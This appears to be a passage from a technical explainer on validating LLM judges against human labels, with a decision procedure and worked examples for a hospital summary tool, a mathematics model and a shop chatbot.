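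This test requires the same people to label many of the same outputs, which large projects can't always arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It takes three human labels for each output, replaces one at random with the LLM's label, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. It repeats this many times on random samples of the outputs. By default, the LLM passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44.

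Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each combination. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. One dataset of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

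Passing either test means the LLM is roughly as good as another annotator from the same group. An evaluator who needs an absolute score still has to measure the judge's bias. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an LLM that shared the views of the larger of two annotator groups often passed, although it didn't represent the smaller one. They recommend testing each group separately when its views matter. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even an LLM that labels at random can pass when agreement is very low.

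### When experts disagree

All these methods assume that human labels reflect a common standard, but some outputs have more than one reasonable label. If two of three experts call a reply offensive, a majority vote records "offensive" as the correct answer and hides the disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found that comparing judges with such combined labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people.

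*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible can then select both. If raters have to choose one, some will lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", and an LLM may lean differently from people. Adding a "maybe" option, with clear instructions for when to use it, can serve the same purpose.

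In the simulations, collecting three ratings per output instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. With one rating per output, a question with a well-defined "maybe" option did as well as an ambiguous question with three.

The researchers then compared five LLMs as judges of toxic online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often with the majority label, which is the usual basis for choosing a judge. But its decisions about which comments to block matched people's in 55% of cases, compared with 84% for the best judge, Mistral Small. This result depends on an assumption about the original raters, who had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic", and a third category that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues assumed that 30% of those who chose the third category would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, Claude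 was the best choice. The existing labels don't show which percentage is right, so the evaluator needs to ask raters which labels they consider reasonable.

For safety decisions, an evaluator also has to choose how to handle outputs that reviewers disagree on. If only one of three doctors thinks a summary is dangerous, majority vote may be the wrong rule. A hospital could investigate every summary that at least one doctor flags as dangerous, and separately report how many all three flagged.

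### A decision procedure

An evaluator can take the following decisions in order. An early answer may make the later steps unnecessary.

1. Decide what the verdict is for and how much error that use can bear. Set any pass mark before looking at the scores. If a verdict will decide one person's case, give someone the authority to examine it and overturn it.
2. Look for a verifier. Use it for every part of the output that it can check, after trying it on correct outputs with unusual wording and on wrong outputs that look right. If it covers everything that matters, there is no need for a judge.
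3. For the remaining parts, find out whether the judge can answer the questions itself or has reference answers that an expert has checked. If neither is true, don't rely on it to decide what is correct. It may still be useful for qualities such as tone, or for detecting change.
4. Measure the judge against expert labels on outputs from the model under test. Count wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each important kind of case and group of people. If the error is too large for the intended use, correct it with expert labels or have experts do the scoring.
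5. Name the person who answers for the result. That person should be able to stop a release, and should decide when a new model, judge or group of users calls for another check. In regulated domains, the law may assign some of these duties.

Breaking down the errors in step 4 can also show how to reduce them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for required points. It wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

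### A hospital summary tool

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that summarises a patient's record for the next doctor. The hospital will use the evaluation to decide whether to release the tool, and an omission from a summary could harm a patient.

Rules in code can compare the drugs, doses and allergies in each summary with the structured part of the record. They can't reliably check the rest, such as whether the summary explains why a doctor stopped a treatment. An LLM judge can read the whole record, so it doesn't have to rely on memory for the facts. But such judges have been poor at noticing subtle omissions, so clinicians should score the summaries used to make the release decision.

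At ten minutes per summary, clinicians would need about 64 hours to label 385 summaries, enough to measure an overall score near 90% to within three points. Showing that dangerous omissions occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries would take about 500 hours, even if they found none. The hospital could start with about 600 summaries, or 100 hours, which would support an upper limit of 1 in 200 if none contained a dangerous omission. While it collected more evidence, it would have to require doctors to check the original record. The sample should include enough patients with long records, rare conditions or notes in another language to reveal large differences between these groups.

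After release, a judge can flag summaries for review, as long as clinicians also read a random sample of those it doesn't flag. A named clinical lead should decide whether to continue. A pass from the judge shouldn't replace the doctor's own check of an individual summary.

### A new mathematics model and a cheaper judge

A laboratory wants to compare its new mathematics model with the previous one on 500 problems, using a cheaper model as the judge. If 400 of the problems have a single final answer, a script can score them. Someone should check the answers the script rejects, in case it has marked 0.5 wrong because the answer key has 1/2.

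The other 100 problems ask for proofs. If the models can write the proofs in Lean, the proof checker can score them once a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statements are right. For proofs in ordinary language, the laboratory should test whether the cheaper model can solve the problems. If it can't, the laboratory should give it solutions and marking schemes that a mathematician has checked. Even with these, the model might reject a valid proof that uses a different method.

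Mathematicians could grade all 100 proofs from each model, which would take 100 hours per model at an hour each. Correcting a weaker judge with expert labels would save at most half of that work, and probably much less. The small number of test problems is a bigger limitation. If each model proves about 60 of the 100, a gap of less than about 14 points between them could be due to chance, however accurate the grading is. That threshold could be lower if both models tend to fail the same problems, but spending money on more problems may still help more than spending it on a better judge.

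The researcher who publishes the results should take responsibility for them, and should report the scores for final answers and proofs separately because they have different kinds of error.

### A shop chatbot after each update

An online shop wants to know whether each update has made its customer-service chatbot worse. It doesn't need an exact score, so a cheap judge may be enough. Rules can check prices, order numbers and refund amounts. The judge can check whether a reply answers the question and follows the shop's written policy, which the judge uses as a reference.

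The shop should run the old and new chatbots on the same questions and have the same version of the judge score both. It should also run the old chatbot twice, to see how much its score varies between identical runs.

The judge from the earlier example passes 90% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones, so if the share of good replies falls from 95% to 90%, the judged score falls from 87% to 84%. With 500 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about ±4.4 points, so the shop could easily miss the decline. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about ±2.2 points. Scoring both versions would then take 4,000 judgments and cost about $1 to $30 at the prices of the five judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

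If the score falls, staff should read some of the replies whose verdicts changed before deciding whether to withdraw the update. They should also read a few whose verdicts did not change, in case the judge missed new mistakes. Complaints and reopened cases are another check. The chatbot's manager can answer for decisions about updates, but the judge shouldn't decide whether a particular customer gets a refund. The shop can apply its refund rules in code and send disputed cases to staff.
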